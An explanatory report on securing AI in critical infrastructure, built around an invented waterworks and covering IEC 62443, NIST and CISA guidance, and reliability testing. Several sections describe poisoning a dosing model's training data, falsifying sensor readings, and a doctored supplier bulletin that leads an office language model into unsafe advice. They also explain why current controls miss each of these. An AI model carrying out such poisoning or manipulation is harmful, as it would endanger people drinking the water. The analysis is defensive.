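# AI in critical infrastructure: safety and security measures beyond current cybersecurity standards

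## AI in critical infrastructure and what assurance means

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that supply a society's essential services, such as energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, defines it as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. In the United States, about 80 percent of the owners and operators are private companies, according to *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things*, an essay from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Owners and operators range from major firms to local water authorities with a single employee, which could make little use of a safeguard that needs a team of machine-learning engineers.

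Most of these services depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. Pump controllers and railway signals are OT, while email and billing are office information technology (IT). Staff can correct a wrong invoice a week later, but an OT error can open a valve and release water that they can't recover.

Automation in OT is decades old, and much of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can read. A machine-learning model derives its rule from past data, often as a mass of numbers that nobody can read as a procedure. Predictive models of this kind take in measurements and output a number or a category, such as the date by which a pump will probably fail. Large language models (LLMs) take in and output text, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. AI agents are software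 that uses such models to take actions without waiting for a person. US federal bodies have used "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new term has the same statutory definition as the old one for now, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary on the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels. Level 0 holds the devices that touch the physical process, and levels 4 and 5 hold the company's business networks. The most useful official account of AI on these levels is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart wrote it with the US National Security Agency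 (NSA), the FBI and agencies from five more countries.

| Purdue level | Typical contents | In a waterworks | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The controller that sets the pump's speed | Lightweight predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
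| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operator screens | The control-room display for one treatment line | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Site management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | Years of flow, temperature and chlorine records | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
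| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Billing, planning, email | Language models and agents for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive models dominate at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. The agencies offer these uses as examples, some established and some only potential, so the table does not measure how widely AI is used. Evidence on the scale of adoption is thin. OpenMined asserts that operators "are now widely deploying" high-risk uses and mentions pipeline management and autonomous railways. In newer guidance reported by ExecutiveGov, the NSA says that organisations are increasingly integrating AI into OT. Neither source gives the number of plants where a model controls equipment, and there may still be few of them.

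A model's Purdue level gives its location but is a poor guide to how much damage its output can do. A level 1 model that only raises an alarm may affect the plant less than an office chatbot whose advice a technician carries out on the equipment. The model's level of authority, meaning how directly its output affects the equipment, matters more. With advisory authority, a person may use or ignore the output, and no plant process waits for their response. With approved authority, the system prepares a specific action that takes effect only if a person accepts it. With automatic authority, the output acts on the equipment directly.

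CISA and its partners distinguish only between passive systems, whose recommendations go through the plant's ordinary procedure for changes, and active systems, which influence control directly. They worry that a problem in an active system can escalate before an operator knows of it. It is useful to divide passive systems further into those that advise an operator and those that ask for approval, because the operator's task differs. An operator with an advisory tool still has to decide what to do, while one asked to approve an action has to find a reason to refuse, possibly at night while handling dozens of other alarms.

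### Safety, security and assurance

Safety means that the equipment harms nobody, and security means that nobody tampers with it. Engineers often use a narrower notion, functional safety, which is the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The joint guidance uses "safety" in this sense throughout. Security specialists usually divide security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the people who need it can get it).

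A secure system can be unsafe. Suppose a water plant has strong passwords, a valid signature on every message between sensor and controller, and no history of intrusions. It uses a model that learned to set chlorine doses from years of data on clear river water. When the first serious flood fills the river with mud and farm runoff, the model adds too little chlorine, and people drink poorly disinfected water. The security log shows nothing unusual because security tools don't look for this kind of failure.

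An insecure system may be safe at a given moment. Suppose engineers tested a dosing controller carefully and it stayed within its limits in every trial, but its remote-access port still has the factory password. The trials are evidence about the software and settings in place at the time. Anyone who finds the port can change both, and the trial results would then no longer apply. Security keeps the tested configuration in place, so without it nobody can rely on the system to stay safe, however good the original engineering was.

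Safety and security sometimes conflict. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is good practice in an office, but in a control room it could keep an operator from stopping a chlorine overdose.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. "Justified" means that the confidence rests on evidence that someone other than the builder could examine. A plant can be safe without assurance if it happens to work but nobody has checked why. "For a stated use" means that the confidence applies only to particular conditions and a particular level of authority for the system. Evidence that a dosing model gives good advice at a lake-fed water treatment plant in summer does not justify letting the same model control dosing automatically at a river-fed plant during a flood.

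Thapa and colleagues describe more fully what an operator needs to be confident about. They use the term operational trustworthiness to mean that a workflow that includes AI should remain bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable under realistic conditions. Those conditions include inputs unlike the training data, deliberate manipulation, failing sensors, missing information and the time pressure of an emergency. Measuring accuracy on last year's data tests almost none of them. The paper also describes bounded deployment, in which the operator deliberately limits the AI system's authority, connections and possible consequences. These limits reduce the evidence an operator needs, because a narrow stated use is easier to justify than a broad one.

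### An invented waterworks

The following plant does not exist, but its problems are realistic. A town's waterworks draws from a river, filters the water and adds chlorine to kill microbes. Some of the chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water and disappears; chemists call this amount the demand. What is left at the outlet is the residual:

residual = dose − demand

On an ordinary day the chlorine demand is 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L), so a dose of 2.5 mg/L leaves a residual of 1.0 mg/L. The demand changes with the weather and the season. Water takes time to pass through the contact tank between the dosing point and the outlet, so a controller that measures chlorine only at the outlet always detects a change late. The operator has therefore installed a predictive model that estimates the demand from flow, temperature, cloudiness and the outlet chlorine level, and sets the dose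 automatically.

The chlorine residual at the outlet must stay between 0.2 and 4 mg/L. Both limits come from US drinking-water rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2009) lists 4 mg/L as the maximum residual for chlorine, alongside effects of long-term exposure such as eye and nose irritation. Waterworks may exceed this maximum for a time when public health requires more disinfection, according to *General requirements*, a copy of the federal text from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. In systems that filter their water, the residual entering the distribution system cannot be less than 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours, according to the eCFR, the online federal code of regulations. The invented plant applies both limits to every reading, which is simpler and stricter than the law.

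A conventional controller can take over the dosing from the model. It sets the dose with a fixed formula based on the flow, then corrects it using readings from the same outlet analyser that the model uses. An independent trip, a protection device with its own sensor and logic, stops the dosing pump when the residual goes above 4 mg/L. The trip protects against too much chlorine but not too little. Once the pump is off, the residual starts to fall towards the lower limit, and an operator or an automatic system has to restore a suitable dose.

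### Four ways it can go wrong

Unfamiliar conditions can cause failures without an attacker. After a storm, the demand jumps to 2.4 mg/L. The model's training data included no water like this, so it still estimates 1.5, and the dose of 2.5 leaves a residual of only 0.1. By the time the outlet analyser registers the drop, a tankful of underdosed water is on its way to the town. Model drift is a slower form of the same problem, in which a model loses accuracy because the data it receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on. CISA and its partners note that changes to the production process can also cause drift, so new filters at the waterworks might be enough.

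A model may work as its designers intended and still do harm if its sensor data is falsified. If an intruder holds the outlet reading at 0.3 mg/L, the model raises the dose to 6 mg/L and the true residual climbs to 4.5 mg/L. The trip, which has its own sensor, then stops the pump. If the intruder instead holds the reading at 3 mg/L, the model cuts the dose to 1.6 mg/L and the true residual falls to 0.1 mg/L. The trip does not activate because the residual is not above 4 mg/L. Switching to the conventional controller does not help either, because it relies on the same falsified reading.

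Training data can be poisoned long before anyone notices. If someone with access to the historian changes old records so that small doses appear to have produced healthy residuals on cold nights with low flow, a model trained on those records will learn the false pattern. It passes its acceptance tests, which use ordinary days, and underdoses on the first cold night. An analyser that read too high for one winter would leave much the same pattern in the records without any malice. OpenMined points out that operators who buy a commercial model often have no access to its training data, so they cannot look for such records themselves.

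Human oversight can fail to stop an unsafe AI recommendation. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an electricity transmission operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that looks up manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An adversary corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The person on shift, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The changed settings then stress neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and slow the recovery.

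At the waterworks, an office language model with only advisory authority summarises a doctored supplier bulletin and suggests adding a correction of 0.9 mg/L to the outlet analyser, which supposedly reads too low. A technician makes the change, and the dosing model then reduces the dose until the display shows an acceptable 1.0 mg/L, although the water contains only 0.1 mg/L. The language model had no connection to the plant's control network, but its output still affected the pump because the technician followed its advice in good faith.

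These cases help illustrate OpenMined's central claim that high-risk deployments need technical and governance measures beyond current cybersecurity and data-handling practice. Baseline controls, meaning those already in current standards for the two fields, would make it harder to falsify the analyser reading or edit the historian. They would do little about the storm, which involves no intruder, and probably not much about the bulletin, which arrived as ordinary post from a supplier.

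The claim looks right for the waterworks. For infrastructure in general, it rests more on argument than on data. OpenMined offers no record of incidents that good baseline controls failed to stop, and it promotes a family of privacy tools as part of the remedy. It also holds that the complexity of these systems is no reason to limit the adoption of AI. The joint guidance is more cautious and advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. The hypothetical waterworks already has a conventional controller that doses the water adequately on most days, so the model's savings in chlorine or gains in reaction time must justify the extra measures it needs.

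## What current cybersecurity standards cover and where they stop

An operator securing the hypothetical waterworks would begin with standards that predate its dosing model. The most relevant is IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, and the International Society of Automation (ISA) helped write it. Most other baseline controls come from standards that apply to any organisation, or from rules for a single sector such as electricity. Since 2025, government agencies and standards bodies have added documents specifically about AI, though several are still drafts.

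### How IEC 62443 works

According to the IEC, an operator following part 3-2 of the series groups the control system's equipment into zones by risk. All communication between zones passes through conduits. The operator then assesses the risk of each zone and conduit in detail and gives it a target security level.

The waterworks might have five zones. The dosing zone contains the outlet analyser, the dosing controller, the pump and the computer that runs the model. The independent trip and its sensor have their own zone, because part 3-2 calls for separating safety equipment from the rest. The historian and the computer that trains new versions of the model form a third zone, the office a fourth, and the pump vendor's remote-access link a fifth. One conduit takes readings from the dosing zone to the historian, and another takes exported data from the historian to the office. A third carries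 a newly trained model into the dosing zone a few times a year. Staff open the vendor's conduit only during maintenance. A firewall on each conduit blocks any traffic the operator has not listed. No conduit joins the office directly to the dosing zone, so an attacker who infects a clerk's computer through an attachment does not automatically gain control of the pump.

Part 3-3 contains the detailed technical requirements, which fall under seven foundational requirements.

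| Foundational requirement | Meaning | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | People, programs and devices prove who they are | Each operator has a personal login |
| Use control | Each of them can do only what its role permits | A planner can see chlorine readings but cannot change the dose |
| System integrity | Nobody can alter software, messages or settings unnoticed | The controller rejects a program file that someone has modified |
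| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read protected information | Network drawings are in encrypted storage |
| Restricted data flow | Traffic moves only where the operator allows it | Firewalls guard the conduits |
| Timely response to events | The system records security events and somebody acts on them | Repeated failed logins at the controller alert the person on call |
| Resource availability | Essential functions survive an attack or come back quickly | A flood of network traffic cannot stop the dosing, and staff hold a tested backup |

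How strictly each requirement applies depends on the security level (SL), which describes the attacker that the zone should withstand. SL 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. SL 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, skills specific to control systems, and moderate resources and motivation. SL 4 covers attackers with the same means and skills but extensive resources and high motivation.

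Higher levels have stricter technical requirements. For logins, SL 1 requires the system to identify and authenticate its human users, though a crew may share an account. From SL 2 up, each user needs a unique identity. SL 3 adds a second factor, such as a code from a hardware token, for anyone connecting over an untrusted network, and SL 4 requires the second factor on every network.

A zone may need more of one property than another, so engineers can write its level as seven numbers in the order of the table. A reasonable target for the dosing zone would be (2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3). Confidentiality gets a 1 because chlorine readings need little secrecy, while integrity and availability get a 3 because a false reading or a stopped controller could hurt people. The series also distinguishes the target level from the capability level (what a product can provide when staff configure it correctly)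 and the achieved level (what the finished installation delivers). If the controller's capability level for integrity is only 2, the operator has to make up the difference, perhaps with a separate device that authenticates the controller's messages.

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail. Security levels (SLs) are not failure rates, so an SL of 3 does not measure how often the model picks a bad dose.

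### Standards for organisations and for the grid

ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to treat them, and records why it adopted or left out each of the 93 reference controls in the 2022 edition. An outside auditor can then certify the management system. The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but the organisation chooses its scope, so a water company could hold one that covers only its billing office.

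The Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now at version 2.0, is a voluntary list of outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST's SP 800-53 is a long catalogue of specific controls, which US federal agencies must use and others may. An agency rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, then tailors the matching baseline of controls. NIST also has a guide for operational technology, SP 800-82, and released a draft revision for comment in September 2026. The draft adds water and wastewater systems to its introduction and follows the structure of the Cybersecurity Framework, according to the announcement of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The announcement does not list AI among the changes.

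The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's critical infrastructure protection rules (NERC CIP) are mandatory for the companies that run the high-voltage grid, but they do not cover waterworks. Grid companies must sort their control systems by how badly a compromise could affect the grid, draw an electronic perimeter around the important ones, vet and train staff, install patches and control configuration changes. They must also manage risks from suppliers and prepare for incidents and recovery.

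Grid companies that rent computing power for AI also have to work out how the mandatory rules fit with newer voluntary advice. In December 2026 the US Department of Energy published a cloud security profile for the energy sector. The profile follows the Cybersecurity Framework and mentions NERC CIP once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026). This consultant's guide identifies six places in the profile that companies under the CIP rules should read closely.

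These standards all define a threat as someone reading, changing or blocking something without permission, and their controls make that harder or help staff recover from it. They don't cover whether a dose of 2.5 mg/L is right for the river water on a given morning, which is left to the process engineers.

### Documents written for AI

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and partner agencies published joint guidance on AI data security. It covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously altered data and drift, which can occur without an attacker. It recommends measures such as encryption, digital signatures and records of where data came from. Signatures and records of origin can expose a forged chlorine record, but they won't catch wrong readings from an analyser with a calibration fault, because those readings will be properly signed.

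The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a baseline specification for AI security, TS 104 223, which is based on a British government code of practice and covers an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI has since developed it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and its partners list TS 104 223 among the leading AI technical standards, along with an ETSI guide to applying it and a report on the security of data supply chains. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned" to IT, and tell operators to judge how far each one applies to a plant.

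That December guidance is the most specific finished document for a plant operator. In unusually firm wording for official advice, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems. They say vendors should warn customers if they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice, which goes beyond the usual practice of disclosing software vulnerabilities. The agencies call it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

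The guidance is sound, but it is voluntary and leaves readers to set the difficult thresholds themselves. CISA and its partners call for "sufficient" testing before a system goes into production but do not define how much is sufficient. Their worked example, a fictional model that predicts generator failures, has targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. It requires only that false alarms be rare and gives no figure for missed failures, the number a safety engineer would probably want first.

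NIST has several more documents under way. It uses "profile" to mean a selection of outcomes from a general framework, prioritised for a particular use. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes a profile for AI and cybersecurity with three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is intended to supplement existing frameworks, not replace them. The text is a preliminary draft, which comes before the first full public draft. NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

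A second NIST project will adapt SP 800-53 into sets of controls for AI, which NIST calls overlays. The project's name changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026 because of the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The dosing model would belong under predictive models.

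For that overlay, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline in January. NIST's method is to match known attacks on AI to existing controls, identify the ones that an organisation should already have, and tailor the controls for each use. Some of the tailoring is useful for a plant:

- Training pipelines, running models and monitoring software get separate identities, with access only to the data and computers that each one needs.
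- Staff who assess a configuration change also consider its effect on the model's behaviour, since a minor change can cause drift or inaccurate outputs.
- The organisation defines quality metrics for a model and is not expected to deploy one that falls short.

The quality metrics are the closest thing to a requirement for safe outputs, but NIST lets the organisation choose them and describes them mainly in terms of trust in the training data and resistance to known attacks. The outline's two examples are predictive maintenance, where the model triggers work orders, and screening job applicants. Neither involves a model that moves a valve or a pump. The overlay also starts from the moderate-impact baseline, which NIST plans to revisit. Under US federal rules, the high rating is reserved for systems whose compromise could have severe or catastrophic effects, including deaths, so a chlorine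 controller might well be rated high.

NIST planned to release the first drafts for public comment by the end of June 2026. The project page, last updated on 20 October, lists only the 2025 concept paper and the January outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

The NIST project most directly relevant to plants is also the least developed. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley list needs that security standards mostly leave out, such as deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation (the system loses functions gradually and openly) and fail-safe operation. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that watches for changes in its environment "outside verified regions of validity",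 which fits the storm at the waterworks well. But the document is a two-page concept note with no requirements. Among other things, Sheh and Stanley ask stakeholders which existing policies need reinterpreting before they can apply meaningfully to AI in critical infrastructure. No draft of the profile seems to have followed so far.

The newest item is a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, which focuses on agents. NIST (2026) released it on 9 November, and comments are open until 18 December. It should give operators and vendors a common vocabulary that later standards can use.

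### The four waterworks failures against these controls

Suppose the waterworks has taken every measure above that it reasonably can. Every zone has reached its target level, and staff follow the finished AI guidance.

The storm still causes the model to underdose the water, even though every login that morning is genuine and every message is intact. IEC 62443 and SP 800-53 both include input validation, which checks that incoming data has a proper form and plausible content, but the readings are valid because the river really is that cloudy. An operator could extend the check to reject conditions missing from the training data, but that takes knowledge of the model, and a security team setting up ordinary input validation would have no particular reason to think of it. The threshold for reverting to non-AI control, which CISA and its partners recommend, would help somewhat. But if the operator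 tied it to the outlet analyser, it would take effect only after the first underdosed water had reached the outlet.

In the case of the falsified analyser, the outcome depends on how the intruder gets in. Zones and logins should stop most attempts that start in the office or on the internet. An intruder already inside the dosing zone could alter messages on their way to the controller. IEC 62443 requires cryptographic protection of messages only from SL 3 upwards. The waterworks has this protection because it set its integrity target at 3, but with a target of 2 it might not. Many older analysers send their reading as a plain electrical current, which cannot carry a signature, so the operator has to protect the cable instead.

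Someone who controls the analyser can defeat all of this by changing its calibration or putting its probe in a bucket of other water. The analyser then sends an authentic message containing a false reading. Input validation is unlikely to catch this, because both false values in the example, 0.3 and 3 mg/L, are within the permitted range of 0.2 to 4 mg/L. Comparing sensors would work better. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, and the waterworks already has one in the independent trip, which reads 0.1 mg/L while the display shows 3 mg/L.

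Access controls and logs make it harder to poison the data in the historian, the database that stores plant readings, and signed records make tampering easier to find afterwards. These measures work less well against an employee whose job includes correcting bad readings, since that person's edits are authorised. They do nothing about errors from a faulty instrument, such as an analyser that read too high for one winter, because nobody altered the records.

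The doctored supplier bulletin passes almost every control, because the office language model is allowed to read supplier mail and the technician has permission to correct the analyser. Defences against prompt injection (text that a model wrongly follows as an instruction) check for instructions, and this bulletin contains only a false statement about the analyser. The agencies' warning about language models and safety decisions applies if staff recognise that they are making a safety decision, but a calibration correction could easily look like routine maintenance to an office worker. Ordinary change control is the most likely to catch the false correction, provided that a second person reviews it and tests a water sample by hand before approving it.

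The standards would probably stop the remote intruder and the outsider who edits data in the historian. They would sometimes catch the bulletin. They would miss the storm and the faulty analyser, the two cases without an adversary. A score from four invented failures has no statistical meaning, but the reasons behind each result should apply to real plants.

### Whether IEC 62443 is enough

Some practitioners think that a plant with good OT security needs little more. In "Control AI Access in the OT Environment", an article in the trade magazine *Food Engineering*, former ISA president Scott Reynolds argues that a company following IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI" because zones and conduits permit only the communication that the operator has explicitly allowed. If an AI feature inside a controller tries to reach the internet or the corporate network, the firewall blocks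 it by default, without a special rule for AI. Lee Coffey of the automation company Rockwell similarly says in the article that AI is one more technology that enlarges the attack surface and doesn't change the basic management of cybersecurity.

Food Engineering cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those, 97 percent lacked proper access controls for AI. Access control is an ordinary safeguard, so the finding gives some support to the view that plants should get basic security right before buying more specialised protections. However, the breaches happened in corporate systems, and a survey of breaches could not count cases where a model gave a wrong answer on an uncompromised computer.

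Isolation can also be impractical. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. If it does, the operator has to open a conduit or give up the feature. The agencies advise operators to ask vendors before purchase whether the product can run on site, and to insist on controlling when AI features are on.

The larger problem is that isolation does not correct a wrong output inside the zone. The dosing model shares a zone with its sensors and the pump and doesn't need to communicate with anything outside, so Reynolds's condition is easy to meet. Even if the firewall blocks every outside connection on the morning of the storm, the model will still add too little chlorine. Poisoning bypasses the isolation because the harmful pattern enters the zone inside a new version of the model, through a conduit that the operator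 opened for updates.

Reynolds might accept all of this, since he was discussing cybersecurity, and he seems to be right about leaks and remote takeovers. But a plant manager looking for a reason to skip further work could easily misread "little risk" as covering physical safety. Mike Carr of the remote-access firm Xona Systems is more cautious in the same article and wants people to approve any change that AI recommends for critical infrastructure. That would deal with some wrong outputs, but it suits slow decisions better than fast ones. If the dosing model adjusts the pump every five minutes, somebody would have to approve 288 changes a day and would be unlikely to think carefully about each.

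### Attackers who use AI

The security levels in IEC 62443 depend on assumptions about attackers. SL 3 differs from SL 2 largely in assuming that the attacker has skills specific to control systems, and SL 4 differs from SL 3 largely in assuming greater resources and motivation. These distinctions made sense while expertise was scarce. Someone who could break into an office network usually knew nothing about the protocols that dosing controllers use, and learning them took months.

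An AI system that supplies the missing expertise makes the standard's attacker categories less reliable. A criminal with general skills and little money may then be able to attempt what the standard expects of an SL 3 attacker. The operator's defences are as strong as before, but its estimate of who might attack them is out of date. A town that chose SL 2 because no specialist would bother with a small waterworks was relying on specialists being scarce. AI can also reduce the labour an attack requires. According to Food Engineering, generative AI can cut the time needed to write a convincing phishing email from 16 hours to five minutes. Phishing takes only general skill, however, so this figure doesn't measure how well AI can attack a controller.

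Official and industry sources say attackers are using AI against operational technology (OT). The NSA's October 2026 OT guidance describes adversaries who use it to automate reconnaissance, develop exploits faster and run larger campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, goes further and contends that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the cybersecurity community. The participants are well placed to notice such a change, but roundtables collect impressions, and the coalition is lobbying for more spending and attention in its own field. Stronger evidence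 would come from trials that count how often an AI system reaches the controllers in a replica of a plant's network, built to a known security level, and record how much human help it needs.

An attack on a physical process also takes more than access to a controller. At the waterworks, a falsely low chlorine reading sets off the trip, while a falsely high one gets past it. To know which value to send, an attacker has to understand the plant's limits and how its protection works. For this reason, CISA and its partners rank network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information among the OT data that most needs protecting. They add that collecting operational data in one place to train AI can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect. An operator's own AI project could therefore give an intruder much of the process knowledge that used to be hard to get.

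A simple response within IEC 62443 is to treat the description of the attacker as an assumption that can become outdated, and to review it more often. Raising the waterworks' authentication target from 2 to 3 would require a second factor when the pump vendor logs in remotely, which even a small utility could probably manage. A water authority with one employee could not meet a target of 4 for every requirement.

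The NSA's guidance recommends a more thorough change, zero trust, under which the network keeps verifying users, devices and communications already inside it. The agency wrote it mainly for national security and defence systems, as ExecutiveGov reports, but the principle would suit the dosing zone, where one compromised device could otherwise send commands to others unchecked. Continuous verification would make it harder for an intruder to move from the model's computer to the pump controller, but it would not stop the model itself, identified and authorised, from setting the pump's dose too low.

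## Why testing alone cannot show high reliability

Functional safety standards limit how often the dosing model may pick a bad dose, which security standards do not. The general standard is IEC 61508, which applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. An engineer using it estimates how often a hazard would hurt people if nothing prevented it, decides how often would be tolerable, and specifies a safety function to reduce the first rate to the second. The larger the required reduction, the higher the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

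### Numerical targets for safety functions

IEC 61508 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour for safety functions that work continuously or are needed often. For functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as a trip, it limits the probability that they fail when needed. The dividing line is one demand a year, according to a guide from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. The bands below come from a poster by PR electronics, another equipment supplier, and the last column converts the hourly rates into years.

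| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

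Suppose the waterworks had no independent trip, so that only the dosing model could prevent a chlorine overdose. The town decides to tolerate one dangerous overdose in 10,000 years, meaning one strong enough to injure people who drink the water. Each plant may last only fifty years, but a country with 10,000 such plants would still expect one dangerous overdose a year. With 8,760 hours in a year, the target is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, near the strict end of SIL 3.

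No formula converts a SIL into a security level, which describes an attacker. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the scope of the next edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but it sets no other requirements for such action and refers readers to IEC 62443. A plant therefore needs both a target SIL and a target security level.

### How long a test would take

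If dangerous failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in a test of length T is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

For 95 percent confidence, the test has to be so long that a system failing at rate λ would get through it without a failure only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

At the waterworks, λ is one in 10,000 years, so the test needs about 30,000 years without a dangerous overdose. A single overdose during the test would raise the total to about 47,000 years, assuming nobody changes the model in response.

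The rule is practical for modest targets. Three failure-free years are enough to support a claim of less than one failure a year. Running many copies at once also shortens the test. A thousand identical waterworks could accumulate the 30,000 years of operation in three decades if the rivers supplying them all had the same conditions.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that when a system passes a test at "95 percent confidence", a system worse than the target would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95 percent probability of meeting the target. To calculate the probability that the system meets the target, the assessor also has to say how likely that seemed before the test.

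The invented plant has a trip, so neither the trip nor the system it backs up has to meet the 10,000-year target alone. But the trip can't prevent dangerous underdoses, so if the town sets the same target for those, the 30,000-year figure still applies.

### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among safety engineers. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) doubted that anyone could show that complex software met requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They did not think this requirement excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that rate would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

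Their central argument concerns an observer with no prior opinion about a system who watches it work for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will last a further time t is then

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten years without a failure, such an observer should give the waterworks a 50 percent chance of running another ten years without one, and a 10 percent chance of running another ninety. To give it a 50 percent chance of running a billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen it run that long without one.

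Finding and fixing faults during the test does not solve the problem, because common faults show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

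Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear in tests of one unit, or 114 years in tests of 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli also extrapolated from the faults that experimenters had removed from a test program to estimate when it would meet the target. Experimenters would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

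Both papers also reject the shortcut of running two separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. If each program failed on one input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail together on one input in a million. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, using separate versions improved reliability by much less than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Similarly, two dosing models trained on the same river records would probably make errors during the same flood.

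Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. They explained that the reliability an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Others had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit for all software, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They also noted that some engineers had used their argument to defend certifying software without any figure for its reliability. That seems the wrong lesson, because the people deciding whether to switch on a critical system need to know if the evidence supports only weak confidence in it.

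### Thirty thousand years in a simulator

Chlorine dosing could take less time to test than aircraft control because it requires less frequent decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for their aircraft-grade target if each test took a tenth of a second, however rarely the real system makes a decision. A system that makes ten decisions a second would need 1.14 million years of testing. One decision an hour would reduce that to about 32 years, and one a day to about 16 months. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and that testers also need time to check whether the answer is right.

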